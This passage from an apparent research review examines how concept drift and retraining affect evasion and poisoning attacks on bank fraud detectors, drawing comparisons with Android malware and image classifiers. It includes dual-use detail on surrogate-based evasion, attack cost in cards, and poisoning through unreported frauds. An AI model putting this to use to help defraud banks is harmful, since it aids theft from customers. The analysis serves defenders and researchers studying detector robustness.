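An attacker's surrogate model can become outdated, just as a bank's detector can. It learns from stolen data what used to look suspicious, so drift may make it a worse guide to the current detector. Carminati and colleagues ran the best test of this. One attacker trained a surrogate on 2012–13 data, which ended 17 months before the attack. Another had the 2014–15 data on which the bank had trained its own detector. Both attackers used a random forest with the same features. The table shows evasion rates averaged over three strategies, which ranged from many small frauds to a few large ones.

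| Detector | Evasion with the 2012–13 surrogate | Evasion with the 2014–15 surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 62% | 58% |
| Neural network | 87% | 88% |
| XGBoost | 84% | 79% |
| Logistic regression | 99% | 99% |
| Learning from analysts' feedback | 70% | 63% |
| Banksealer | 84% | 84% |

The old data worked as well as the new, and slightly better against three of the detectors. Old data is unlikely to be better in general, so those differences probably reflect chance or the particular surrogates. But the 17-month gap did not clearly weaken the attacks, which suggests that someone with an old leaked dataset could be nearly as dangerous as someone with a current one.

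However, some features of the test favour old data. The frauds in both datasets were synthetic and made from the same kinds of scenario, so the difference between fraud and genuine behaviour had little chance to drift. Real criminals changed their methods between 2013 and 2015, and a surrogate trained on real frauds might have become outdated faster. Both datasets also came from the same bank. Both attackers had recent information about each victim, including the payments from the month before the attack, so only what the surrogate had learned about fraud in general was old.

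The quality of the surrogate can matter more than its age. Biarese's 2022–23 master's thesis, *AdvBench*, compared attacks on detectors that retrained every two weeks. Attacks that followed a model's gradients stole far less than those that used only its decisions, except when the attacker knew everything about the target. Biarese attributes the gap to the less accurate surrogate used in the gradient attacks.

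### Can updates stop a fast attack?

An attack pattern may also stop working once the bank updates its model. In the FRAUD-RLA paper, Lunghi and colleagues suggest this, but also that fraudsters could attack so quickly that the model may adapt to drift too slowly to block them. Their experiments can't show which effect is stronger, because they count frauds instead of days and the paper reports no retraining during the attack.

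At the 2013 sample's rate of 246 frauds a day from all criminals combined, 300 attempts would take just over a day, 1,000 about four days and 4,000 about 16 days. An attacker responsible for a tenth of all the fraud would need about 12, 41 and 163 days respectively.

The bank also takes time to respond. In one set-up that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested, the bank retrains every night and gets complete labels after seven days, so it could learn from a missed fraud about eight days after it happened. To make 1,000 attempts in that time, an attacker would need to make 125 a day, which is half the daily fraud in the sample. That seems a lot for one group, although a large criminal operation that spread its payments across many banks might manage it.

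In 2023, Lunghi and colleagues argued that card fraud attacks may be slow enough for concept drift to matter, because attackers' supply of cards is limited and feedback is delayed. Researchers commonly assume that attacks happen too quickly for this. Lunghi and colleagues note that someone with unlimited cards could use each card once and finish before the model changed, but they leave open how many cards a realistic attacker would need.

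FRAUD-RLA assumes that each refused payment also blocks its card, so its results partly show how long an attack can last. Against the random forest on the 2013 sample, when the attacker cannot change 75% of the inputs, the attack would lose about 160 cards in its first 300 attempts and 430 in its first 1,000. On simulated payments, when the attacker cannot change the aggregated features, it would lose about 2,900 cards in 4,000 attempts and still do hardly better than an ordinary thief. If investigators confirm some of the refused payments as fraud, the bank also gets new training examples long before the missed frauds are reported.

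The neural network was much easier to fool. On the 2013 sample it accepted 88% of the first 300 attempts, so an attacker would lose only about 36 cards and could profit almost at once. An update a week later would be too slow to prevent that. It is therefore plausible that attacks can succeed before an update arrives when the detector is easy to fool, but doubtful when the attacker must lose hundreds of cards to learn how to get past it.

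A slow attack can also survive retraining. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti et al., 2023) simulated attacks on bank detectors that retrained on new transactions, including frauds they had missed. The detectors caught the attacks between 55% and 91% of the time when the attacker had partial or no knowledge of the system. Even so, the attacks lasted up to a couple of months and stole €41,995 to €388,342 on average. The attackers imitated each victim's habits, and their accepted frauds also poisoned the detector's training data, so the duration doesn't show how long a single evasion pattern keeps working.

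Frequent retraining does not guarantee that a gap will close. In the card streams from 2013 to 2015, daily retraining on delayed labels was only slightly better than a frozen model, so routine updates may not catch an attacker's pattern unless the bank has labelled examples of it. Carminati and colleagues did not test this, because they kept their detectors fixed throughout the February 2015 attack.

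## Why would drift make a model easier or harder to attack?

None of the studies so far attacked one unchanged detector month after month as its training data aged. A simple model of fraud scores can show why such a test might find that drift makes the detector either easier or harder to attack.

### A model with two bell curves

Suppose a detector scores every payment and flags those above a threshold, t, of 1.5. The scores of genuine payments follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Fraud scores follow a curve of the same width with a higher mean, m. An attacker can alter any fraud to lower its score by a = 1. A fixed drop is realistic for at least one kind of detector, since the attack by Fok and colleagues on a logistic regression lowered the score of every fraud it altered by the same amount.

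Let Φ(z) be the share of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below z. For example, Φ(1.5) is 0.933. Then

- Clean recall = Φ(m − t)
- Robust recall = Φ(m − t − a)
- Attack success rate = 1 − Φ(m − t − a) ÷ Φ(m − t)
- Share of genuine payments wrongly flagged = 1 − Φ(t)

The first three depend only on the attacker's drop, a, and on the distance m − t between the average fraud and the threshold. Drift in fraud changes m, and the bank chooses t. Fok and colleagues reported a fall in recall from 0.92 to 0.56. In this model, that fall would take a drop of about 1.25, which is a rough guide to the size of a, although their attack seems to have left some frauds unaltered.

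| | m | t | Clean recall | Robust recall | Attack success rate | Genuine payments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before drift | 3 | 1.5 | 93% | 69% | 26% | 6.7% |
| Case 1: frauds drift toward the threshold | 2 | 1.5 | 69% | 31% | 55% | 6.7% |
| Case 2: the bank then lowers the threshold | 2 | 0.5 | 93% | 69% | 26% | 31% |
| Case 3: frauds drift away from the threshold | 4 | 1.5 | 99% | 93% | 6% | 6.7% |

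### Why frauds near the threshold are easier to hide

In case 1, frauds come to look more like genuine payments, and their average score falls from 3 to 2. The detector misses more of them even without an attack, and an attack also works on a larger share of the frauds the detector still catches. Before the drift, about three quarters of detected frauds scored above 2.5, so they would stay above the threshold if an attack lowered their scores by 1. After the drift, fewer than half of detected frauds score that high.

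This is the argument from distance to the decision boundary, the dividing line between inputs that a model flags and inputs that it accepts. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write it as a sum:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of cases the model gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to push them across. On this account, models are vulnerable because so much of their data lies near the boundary. Among frauds in case 1, natural and boundary error add up to 7% + 24% = 31% before the drift and 31% + 38% = 69% after it.

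If the drift continued until m was 1, the boundary error would fall back to 24%, because the detector would catch only 31% of frauds even without an attack. The attack success rate would still rise to 78%.

In fact, it rises with every further fall in m, for a reason that comes from the study of how machines wear out. Bagnoli and Bergstrom (2004), in *Log-concave Probability and its Applications*, discuss the failure rate, which is the chance that a machine still running at a given age breaks down at that age. If we replace age with score, a detected fraud is a machine that has lasted beyond t, and the attack succeeds if the machine would have broken down before t + a. With r(z) as the failure rate at z standard deviations above the mean,

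attack success rate = 1 − exp(−∫ r(z) dz), where z runs from t − m to t − m + a

As m falls, the range of z moves up. If r rises with z, the integral and the attack success rate both grow. Bagnoli and Bergstrom prove that r rises with z for any density whose logarithm is concave, such as the normal density.

Other shapes can give the opposite result. Their theorems also imply that r falls if the logarithm of the density curves upward and the density tapers off to zero, as happens in some distributions with a long tail of very high scores. Drift toward the threshold would then lower the attack success rate, although robust recall would still fall. A bank can plot the scores of its confirmed frauds to see which shape they have.

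### What can the bank do with the threshold?

In case 2, the bank responds by lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 0.5. The average fraud is again 1.5 above the threshold, so clean recall, robust recall and the attack success rate return to their original values. But the detector now flags 31% of genuine payments, up from 6.7%.

Neither figure is realistic for a bank. Suppose instead that the bank flags one genuine payment in 2,000, which means a threshold of 3.29, and that the average fraud scores 4.79. All the recall figures are the same as before. On a day with 200,000 payments, the detector raises about 100 false alarms. If fraud scores drift down by 1 and the bank lowers the threshold to match, the detector raises about 2,200. A bank that can check only 100 payments a day can't lower the threshold that far, so it has to accept most of the loss in recall.

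In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) derived the best possible classifiers under attack for normal models of this general kind. They found that the trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy grows when one class is much more common than the other, and this imbalance is extreme in fraud data.

With a fixed alert budget, the detector can also become easier to attack even when fraud has not changed. If the number of genuine payments doubles in December and the team can still handle only 100 false alarms, the threshold has to rise from 3.29 to 3.48. Clean recall then falls from 93% to 90%, robust recall falls from 69% to 62%, and the attack success rate rises from 26% to 31%.

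Drift can also help the defender. In case 3, the average fraud score rises to 4, perhaps because careful thieves have moved to another bank and left cruder ones behind. The detector now catches nearly every fraud, and an attack that used to hide 26% of the frauds it caught now hides 6%.

### When attack success falls but more fraud gets through

Case 4 has two kinds of fraud. Half are careful imitations of the customer, with an average score of 2, and half are crude purchases, with an average score of 5. The threshold is again 1.5, and the attacker can still lower any score by 1. The careful half then drifts down to an average of 0, where its scores look just like those of genuine payments. The results for 1,000 frauds are as follows.

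| | Careful frauds average 2 | Careful frauds average 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Detected without an attack | 846 | 533 |
| Still detected under attack | 651 | 500 |
| Detected frauds that escape | 195 | 33 |
| Clean recall | 85% | 53% |
| Robust recall | 65% | 50% |
| Attack success rate | 23% | 6% |

The detector now stops fewer frauds, with or without an attack, even though its attack success rate has fallen almost fourfold. The rate counts only frauds that the detector would catch if they were unaltered, and it has fallen because 93% of the careful frauds now get through unaltered and are no longer counted. The frauds still counted are almost all crude ones that score far above the threshold.

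This doesn't contradict Bagnoli and Bergstrom's result, which covers a single normal group. A density whose logarithm curves downward has only one peak, and the density of these fraud scores has two.

Researchers disagree about which measure to prefer. *RobustBlack* (2024), which compares attacks on image classifiers, uses the attack success rate because robust accuracy reflects a model's clean performance as well as its resistance to attack. But the attack success rate also depends on clean performance, which determines the cases in its denominator. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, use both measures, linked by the same formula as clean and robust recall. If a study gives clean and robust recall for each period, readers can calculate the attack success rate, but they can't calculate the two recall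 figures from the attack success rate alone.

*REPLICANT* (2026), a study of attacks on Android malware detectors, found that attack success rose from 70% on malware from the training year to 95% on malware from three years later, as case 1 predicts. But the test used only malware that every detector in the comparison caught, so it could not count malware that detectors already missed because of drift.

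### What the model leaves out

The model treats a as fixed, but it can change when new features start to matter. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, trained a neural network on artificial data with 100 dimensions, only one of which separated the two classes. The median distance to the decision boundary was 2.5 along that dimension and 102 within three randomly chosen directions that carried no information about the class. Training had left the network almost insensitive to features that did not help it separate the classes.

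A fraud model trained before strong customer authentication would probably treat the location of the shop's bank in a similar way. If that location becomes a sign of fraud, the old model misses frauds that only the location would reveal, and a thief gains little by changing it. A retrained model would catch more of these frauds, but a thief could then try to evade it by choosing a shop whose bank is elsewhere. So *a* could grow even as clean recall recovers.

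Some evidence suggests that retraining changes what a model relies on. On the simulated Sparkov payments, *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* found that the reasons behind fraud scores shifted about 30% more from month to month when the researchers retrained the model on a growing history than when they froze it. The researchers did not attack the model, so whether retraining made it easier or harder to attack is unknown.

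Drift can also change features that the attacker does not control. Suppose a detector flags expensive electronics bought with any card less than 90 days old. If thieves used to steal cards that were about 10 days old and now steal cards that are about 80 days old, the frauds are much closer to the 90-day boundary. But a thief can't immediately make an 80-day-old card older, so the attack is no easier than before. Measuring distance to the boundary across all features would wrongly suggest that the detector had become easier to attack. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured distance separately for different sets of directions, and a fraud test could similarly measure it using only the features that a thief can change.

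Another assumption is that a fraud with a lower score is always easier to hide. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) call a classifier margin-consistent if its scores rank inputs in the same order as their distances to the decision boundary. They prove that a cut-off on the score can separate fragile decisions from solid ones, for every size of attack, only if the classifier is margin-consistent. Most of the image classifiers they tested came close, with rank correlations of up to 0.86, but two did not. In a fraud model like those two, drift could lower the scores of frauds without making them easier to hide, or make them easier to hide without changing their scores.

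All the classifiers in that comparison had been trained for robustness, unlike most fraud models. A random forest is likely to have an uneven boundary because its score changes in steps. Clean recall does not determine robustness across different types of detector either. In the FRAUD-RLA tests on simulated payments, the forest and the neural network had almost the same m − t in the score model but very different values of a.

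Attackers who adapt cause the most awkward problem. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) describes adversarial drift as changing only the malicious class and always aiming to defeat the classifier in use. In case 1, m falls by 1, the same drop an attacker can achieve, so clean recall after the drift (69%) equals robust recall before it.

If the frauds drifted because thieves had already altered them as far as they could, the thieves can't lower the scores further and the detector will keep catching 69%. A researcher who treats the later frauds as unaltered and lowers their scores by 1 again would report a robust recall of 31%, which counts the attackers' ability twice. If the drift had some other cause, such as a change in the kinds of shop that thieves use, 31% would be the right figure. A researcher can't tell from the scores alone which case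 applies.

### Which predictions could a test refute?

With a single group of frauds, the model makes a prediction that is easy to check. Clean recall fixes the distance to the threshold, so robust recall in any later period should be

Φ(Φ⁻¹(clean recall) − a)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share back into a distance. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses the same step for linear image classifiers. If such a classifier gets 1% of images wrong after the addition of random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, its boundary must be 2.33 × 0.1 = 0.23 away from the original image. The paper found that this rule also worked well for neural networks.

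An attack in the first period would give the value of a, and attacks in later periods would test it. Nobody appears to have done this on fraud data, but published figures for images allow a rough check. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured the accuracy of image classifiers with and without attacks, on ordinary test images and on images altered by effects such as fog and blur. The classifier that was most robust on ordinary images had a clean accuracy of 93.2% and a robust accuracy of 70.7% on them, which gives a = 0.95. Its clean accuracy on the altered images was 76.0%, so the formula predicts a robust accuracy of 41%. The measured figure was 44%, whereas a constant attack success rate would have given 58%.

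For a much weaker classifier in the same table, the formula predicts 23% and a constant attack success rate predicts 34%. The measured figure was 25%. A fixed drop in score was a better guide than a fixed attack success rate for both classifiers, but two is a small sample, and each figure is an average over many kinds of shift. An attacker can also change every pixel of an image, but not every feature of a payment.

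On fraud data, the check would need more frauds than most public test sets contain. Suppose clean recall in a later month is 69%. Robust recall should then be 31% if a is still 1, and 23% if a has grown to 1.25. An 80% chance of telling these apart would require about 240 frauds, and more after allowing for the uncertainty in clean recall. Fok and colleagues' test set had about 100 frauds.

Case 2 suggests another test, which doesn't require normal scores. The researcher takes a frozen model and lowers its threshold in a later month until clean recall returns to its original level. If all the frauds have moved down by the same amount and a has not changed, so will robust recall. If robust recall does not return to its original level, drift has done something other than bring the frauds closer to the threshold. They may have spread out or split into groups, or a may have changed. This test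 is only for diagnosis, since the bank probably couldn't handle the extra alerts.

If clean recall and the attack success rate both fell, that would rule out a single normal group with a fixed a. It would not confirm case 4, because a researcher who can invent groups after seeing the results can explain almost anything. Researchers therefore need to define the groups beforehand, for example by using the fraud types that investigators already record. Within each group, attack success should then rise as clean recall falls, following the rule for a single group.

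The cause of the drift is harder to test, but a second detector could help. The bank would train it on the same data and use it to score payments but never to block them, so fraudsters would get no feedback from it. A much larger fall in fraud scores on the detector in use would suggest adversarial drift, and a risk of counting the same attack twice. If scores fell about equally on both detectors, natural drift would be the more likely explanation, but this evidence would be weaker because attacks often transfer from one model to another.

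## What happens when drift, attacks and retraining are measured together?

No published study appears to attack a fraud detector in successive periods and report the attack success rate for each. Several have done part of this. Ozechi followed a fraud detector through four later windows, with and without retraining, but did not attack it. Carminati and colleagues attacked bank detectors using surrogates of different ages, but only in one month. Paladini and colleagues attacked detectors that kept retraining, and reported how long the attacks lasted and the amount stolen.

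Bayram and Cordy (2026), in *Feature-Context Consistency*, tested a detector of phishing accounts on the Ethereum blockchain against attacks and drift. The detector compares each account's features with the average features of the accounts it deals with, because a newly created fraudulent account has no real history with them. It separated four kinds of simulated attacker from genuine accounts with an AUC of at least 0.96. When the data drifted over 20 steps and the model was not updated, false alarms stayed close to the intended 5%, while a similar network that ignored the connected accounts wrongly flagged 89% to 100% of genuine accounts.

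The drift result is about false alarms, so it doesn't show whether attackers become harder to catch as the data change. In two of the four attacks, the neighbours' average features were random numbers, which is the kind of mismatch the detector checks for.

### Loan applications without dates

The closest study in consumer finance is *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026). The study uses about 396,000 loans from the American peer-to-peer lender Lending Club, and its models predict whether a borrower will repay. The attacker is an applicant who will default and can alter only fields that applicants might plausibly misstate, such as income, existing debt and the purpose of the loan.

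They trained a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer (a network that weighs its inputs against one another) on ordinary loans. They then retrained each model on data in which 20% of the examples were attacked loans. The table shows the share of defaults that the transformer caught. The fast gradient sign method is the attack that Fok and colleagues used on card payments. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that moves an input across the decision boundary.

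| Training data | Unaltered loans | Fast gradient sign attack | DeepFool attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loans | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| With fast gradient sign examples | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| With examples from all four attacks | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

DeepFool made the ordinary transformer miss a third of the defaults it had caught before. Training on fast gradient sign examples seems to have worked extremely well against that attack, but oddly, the model caught 94% of the altered defaults and only 68% of the unaltered ones.

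The logistic regression's results help to explain this. After the same training, it caught 71% of unaltered defaults and 87% of altered ones. An attack designed against a logistic regression can only make a default look safer to that model, so recall can't rise. The researchers must therefore have designed the test attacks against a different model, probably the one with ordinary training. They also seem to have altered only loans that defaulted, since each model recognised the same share of good loans with and without these attacks. A model trained on such data can treat the alteration itself as a sign of default. Niewzwaag and colleagues give a similar explanation for the improvement.

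The results therefore probably show how well a model with adversarial training withstands attacks designed for the version without it. By that measure, training on all four attacks worked best. With that training, the transformer's recall was at least 0.73 under every attack, while the ordinary version's fell to 0.51.

The size of the changes is also uncertain. Niewzwaag and colleagues rescaled the inputs to run from 0 to 1, then used the fast gradient sign attack to change each editable numeric input by 0.1. The highest income in the raw data is $8.7 million. Unless they removed it as an outlier, a change of 0.1 in income corresponds to about $870,000, nearly 12 times the average income.

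Niewzwaag and colleagues' study can't measure drift because they dropped each loan's issue date and their cross-validation assigns loans to training and test sets regardless of that date. They acknowledge that the results may not hold for other periods, and call for work on robustness under temporal drift and policy changes.

### Seven malware detectors over three years

The closest evidence on drift, attacks and retraining together comes from research on Android malware. *REPLICANT* uses 224,965 Google Play apps dated 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malicious. The researchers trained seven detectors, including linear models, a random forest and neural networks, on three sets of features. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds and two training years.

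The attacker adds pieces of code from harmless apps to a malicious app, which still works. A program learns from a surrogate model which pieces to add and when to submit the app to the real detector. The detector returns only a label, malicious or harmless, and the attacker can submit each app up to 20 times. On malware from the year after training, the attack succeeded 78.8% of the time, with an average of 7.4 submissions.

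The table shows what happened as the detectors aged. For comparison, the researchers also ran an attacker that chose its changes at random.

| Malware from | Missed without an attack | Learned attack succeeds | Random attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training year | 36% | 70.0% | 46.2% |
| One year later | 64% | 78.7% | 58.9% |
| Two years later | 87% | 89.4% | 77.1% |
| Three years later | 95% | 95.4% | 87.6% |

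Drift made random attacks almost as effective as learned ones. The gap between them fell from 24 percentage points in the training year to 8 points three years later.

The losses from drift and attacks also multiply. If the attack success rates applied to all the malware that the detectors caught, robust recall would be 0.64 × 0.30, or 19%, in the training year and 0.05 × 0.046, or 0.2%, three years later. Drift accounts for a 13-fold fall, and the rise in attack success for a further fall of about 6.5-fold.

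These are rough estimates. The attack figures cover only malware that every detector caught, which is probably easier to detect than the rest, so true robust recall may be lower. The shares of missed malware come from detectors trained on 2021 data, while most of the attack figures also include detectors trained on 2022 data. Still, the previous section's score model, fitted to the training year, predicts attack success of about 85%, 93% and 96% for the three later years, not far from the measured 79%, 89% and 95%.

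The age of the attacker's data made no measurable difference to the attack's success. When the surrogate and the detector had the same design and features, the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time, whether their training data came from the same year or different years. Using a different type of model lowered the rate to 87.4%, and using different features lowered it to 78.8%. When the year, model type and features all differed, the rate was 73.0%. The time gap was only one year, but the result agrees with Carminati and colleagues' bank test, where a surrogate trained on data 17 months old worked as well as a recent one. In both cases, keeping the model's features secret or changing them would probably help a defender more than waiting for stolen data to go out of date.

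### Which updates keep a detector accurate and robust?

The researchers then compared five ways of maintaining a detector over three years. F1 over time is the AUT of the monthly F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, and attack success is averaged in the same way. The white-box attacker could see the detector's confidence scores during its training.

| Update policy | F1 over time | White-box attack success | Label-only attack success |
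|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning, 400 new labels a month | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training, then frozen | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then active learning | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Retraining on clean and attacked cases together | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Active learning nearly doubled the detectors' F1 but barely affected how well the attacks worked. It trained the detectors on new malware, but none of the examples were malware that an attacker had disguised.

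*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) describes a weakness that this kind of retraining does not fix. Linear models and standard neural networks start by adding up the evidence from an app's features, so harmless features can cancel out malicious ones. Suppose a linear detector adds 3 points for a feature typical of malware, subtracts 1 for each feature typical of harmless apps, and flags any app with a positive total. An attacker can avoid detection by adding four harmless features to a malicious app, which lowers its total from 3 to −1.

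If new malware has a different telltale feature, retraining can give that feature 3 points, and detection recovers. But each harmless feature still subtracts 1, so adding the same four harmless features still evades detection. Training on attacked examples can change this, because they combine malicious and harmless features under the label "malicious". This can't be the whole explanation, since a random forest doesn't add up points in this way.

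Adversarial training had the opposite result. Attack success fell almost to zero, but F1 over time was only 29.5 because the frozen detectors kept missing new malware, which would rarely have needed any disguise to evade them.

Tax and colleagues suggested in 2021 that robustness and drift are closely linked, because a robust fraud detector makes it harder for criminals to devise new fraud that gets through. In the malware data, adversarial training slowed the decline by only 2.8 points of F1 over three years, and it lowered F1 in the first month from 80.4 to 74.8. It raised the random forest's F1 over time from 23.5 to 31.8 but made three of the seven detectors slightly worse.

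Active learning after adversarial training restored most of the lost detection, but attack success rose to 19.4%. The monthly updates contained no attacked examples, so they probably weakened what the model had learned from those used in adversarial training. The policy in the last row avoids this by simulating new attacks on each month's malware and adding the results to the update. Its F1 was less than one point below that of ordinary active learning.

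The near-zero figures may overstate how robust the hardened detectors are, because the attackers learned their methods in the training period and did not adapt as the detectors changed. In a separate test on hardened detectors that had not been updated, the white-box attack succeeded 9.9% of the time and an older attack 16.3%, which is still low but well above 0.1%. The active learning result is more striking because the attackers did not adapt, since even methods up to three years old beat the updated detectors 98.2% of the time.

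Herzog and colleagues changed the model's structure to remove the weakness. Their detector keeps the strongest evidence of each kind instead of adding everything up, and its final score can never fall when an attacker adds a feature. They tested detectors over 30 months of active learning, with and without attacks. None of the five attack families evaded the new detector, and it had the highest F1 under attack. The guarantee covers only additions, which suits malware because removing code may break it. A thief can lower a payment amount as easily as raise it, so the method would not protect a payment model against lowered amounts.

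### When attackers gain new techniques

The update comparison also kept the attackers' techniques the same for three years, which favored the detectors. In another experiment, *REPLICANT* hardened the detectors using only half of the available code pieces, then gave the attacker the other half in steps of 10% of the total. Each step therefore added techniques that the detectors had never seen.

The white-box attack succeeded 8.7% of the time when the attacker had the same half of the pieces as the defender, and 91.3% of the time when the attacker had all of them. It succeeded more often throughout against detectors hardened with the older attack, rising from 49.5% at the start to 96.1% at the end. But hardening against the full set had kept attack success to 9.9%, so the method works when the defender knows what the attacker can do.

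This matters for payments because fraudsters do gain new abilities, such as registering stolen cards in digital wallets. A simulated attack designed before wallets existed would not include that technique. Monthly retraining on attacked cases might not help, because the simulated attacks would still use the old techniques until someone added the new one. The experiment did not test how quickly a detector recovers once its defenders have seen a new technique.

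### Benchmarks that test attacks and drift separately

Most malware research still treats drift and attacks separately. In *TIF*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a ten-year dataset to study natural drift and left adversarial drift for future work. In *DeepTrust*, Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) describe a public competition with separate tracks for attacks that edit the model's inputs, attacks that modify real apps, and drift. Entrants trained models on apps from 2017 to 2019, which were then tested on apps from 2020 to 2022.

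Detectors ranked very differently across the tracks. DREBIN, a linear detector from 2014, came first for drift, with an AUT of 0.79. It caught 77% of the test malware without an attack, but none when the attacker could change 100 features. DeepTrust, a sequence of neural networks trained in different ways, came second for drift, with an AUT of 0.78, and still caught 20% of the malware under the same attack.

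The organisers had most of what they needed to measure both effects. The malware in the attack tracks came from three different years, but the published scores combine all three. Reporting recall for each year, with and without the attack, would have shown whether the detectors became easier to fool over time. *REPLICANT* shares an author group with work that does account for time. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) also uses monthly windows, adapting detectors to one month's malware and testing them on the next. In its data, 27% to 50% of the malware families in each month were absent the month before.

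Splitting data by time can lower measured robustness, even when the data cover a short period. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested network intrusion detectors first with a random split, then by training on the earliest 70% of each type of traffic and testing on the latest 30%. A neural network's robustness score fell from 0.91 with the random split to 0.80 with the time-ordered one, while the scores of two tree-based models fell only from 0.998 to about 0.98. This suggests that the random splits common in studies of the 2013 card sample could overstate robustness, by an amount that may depend on the model.

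The same study held out whole types of intrusion to test whether detectors could catch new ones. With the random split, XGBoost had a robustness score of 0.998 but detected only 40% of the unfamiliar intrusions. Resistance to small changes in known attacks therefore did not show that a model could detect new ones. Likewise, a fraud test that only alters old frauds can't show whether a model will detect new types of fraud.

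Research on images has a similar gap. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) notes that most benchmarks rarely study natural shifts and adversarial examples together. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models under 213 conditions, but did not attack the naturally shifted images. They found that robustness to artificial changes, which include adversarial examples, often brought little or no robustness to natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data. When Li and colleagues attacked shifted images, even their most robust classifier did much worse than it did under attack on ordinary images.

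### How much of this applies to payments?

Malware and payment fraud are both rare, attackers in both change their methods to avoid detection, and detection models lose accuracy without updates. But malware made up 10% of the apps, whereas fraud is often about 0.2% of payments, so a bank would need far more data to measure attack success each month with the same precision.

The number of attempts is a bigger difference. A malware author can easily submit one app 20 times, while a fraudster may lose the card after one refused payment. *REPLICANT* also tested something closer to a single attempt, in which the attacker altered malware until it fooled the surrogate, then sent it to the real detector without further changes. This succeeded 43.3% of the time, compared with 78.8% for the attacker who could keep trying. For card fraud, 43.3% is probably the better comparison, though it still assumes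 an attacker with a good surrogate and full control over the changes.

Controlling a model's inputs is harder for attackers in payments than in malware. A malware author has the whole app and can work out how each added piece changes its features, while a thief can't see many of the fraud model's inputs. The malware results can't show how these hidden features would interact with drift.

The malware detectors also aged much faster than the fraud models. Those trained on 2021 data missed 64% of malware a year later. In the card data from 2013 to 2015, a frozen model scored at most about a sixth lower than one retrained daily. If detection of unaltered fraud falls slowly, the distance between fraud scores and the threshold should also change slowly, and attack success may rise much less than it did for malware. Retraining may also help less. In the malware study, active learning raised F1 by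 87%. On the IEEE-CIS payments, Ozechi found that retrained detectors had an F1 only 6.4% to 9.5% higher than the frozen one, although the retrained detectors learned without fraud labels.

How a study defines the rare class can also change its results. *REPLICANT* counted an app as malicious if at least two antivirus engines flagged it. When the researchers required four, the detectors missed less malware, but attack success rose from 78.8% to 94.1%. They attribute the rise to a larger test set and better surrogates. A fraud study might get different attack figures if it counted only frauds confirmed by investigators instead of every disputed payment, even with the same payments and attack.

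Banks would find the best update policy harder to copy because fraud labels arrive late. The malware detectors received labels each month for 400 apps that the model was uncertain about. A bank doing the same would check about 13 extra payments a day, which is 13% of capacity for a team that can investigate 100 a day. The team would be checking borderline payments, many of them genuine, while customers waited for answers. If customers had several weeks to dispute a charge, labels for all the other payments would arrive too late for the next monthly update.

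In one respect, ordinary retraining may work better for banks than it did in the malware study, where the active learning updates never included attacked apps. When a real attack on a bank succeeds, some customers notice the charges and report them, so some disguised frauds eventually enter the training data with the correct label. A bank under steady attack would therefore get some of the benefit of retraining on attacked cases without simulating any, but only after losing money and only for techniques that criminals had already used. Unreported frauds would be labelled as genuine and could teach the model to accept more of them, which is a form of poisoning.

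## Can retraining and drift monitoring be attacked?

Attackers can exploit retraining because unreported frauds enter the next training set as genuine payments. As Biarese points out, a successful evasion attack on a periodically retrained model is therefore also a poisoning attack, even if the attacker does nothing more.

### One retraining cycle

Suppose a bank flags any payment with an estimated fraud probability of 5% or more. Its training data include 1,000 transfers of about €500 to new recipients, 30 of them fraudulent, so the model estimates a 3% risk and the bank accepts such transfers. Over the next two weeks another 1,000 arrive, 100 of them frauds by a new gang. The bank accepts them all, and only 10 victims have complained by the time it retrains the model.

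| Training data | Transfers | Labelled as fraud | Estimated risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old data only | 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% | Accept |
| Old and new, after 10 reports | 2,000 | 40 | 2.0% | Accept |
| Old and new, after 80 reports | 2,000 | 110 | 5.5% | Flag |
| Old and new, with every label correct | 2,000 | 130 | 6.5% | Flag |

The real risk of these transfers rose from 3% to 10%, yet retraining lowered the model's estimate to 2%. The error can spread to similar payments. If the model had scored slightly larger transfers just above the 5% threshold, the mislabelled examples could lower their scores below it, and the gang could steal more each time. Late reports repair the damage only if the bank corrects the old labels. If 20 victims never report, 20 frauds stay in the data as genuine payments.

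### The Politecnico di Milano experiments

Most of the evidence on poisoning in banking comes from a group at Politecnico di Milano. Paladini and colleagues used transfers from one Italian bank. Their six detectors used 475,767 transfers from October 2014 to February 2015. About 1% were fraudulent, and nearly all of those frauds were synthetic. The attacker trained a surrogate model on transfers from December 2012 to September 2013, then targeted 30 customers for two months. After each successful round, the attacker waited for the bank to retrain its detector, then tried to steal more.

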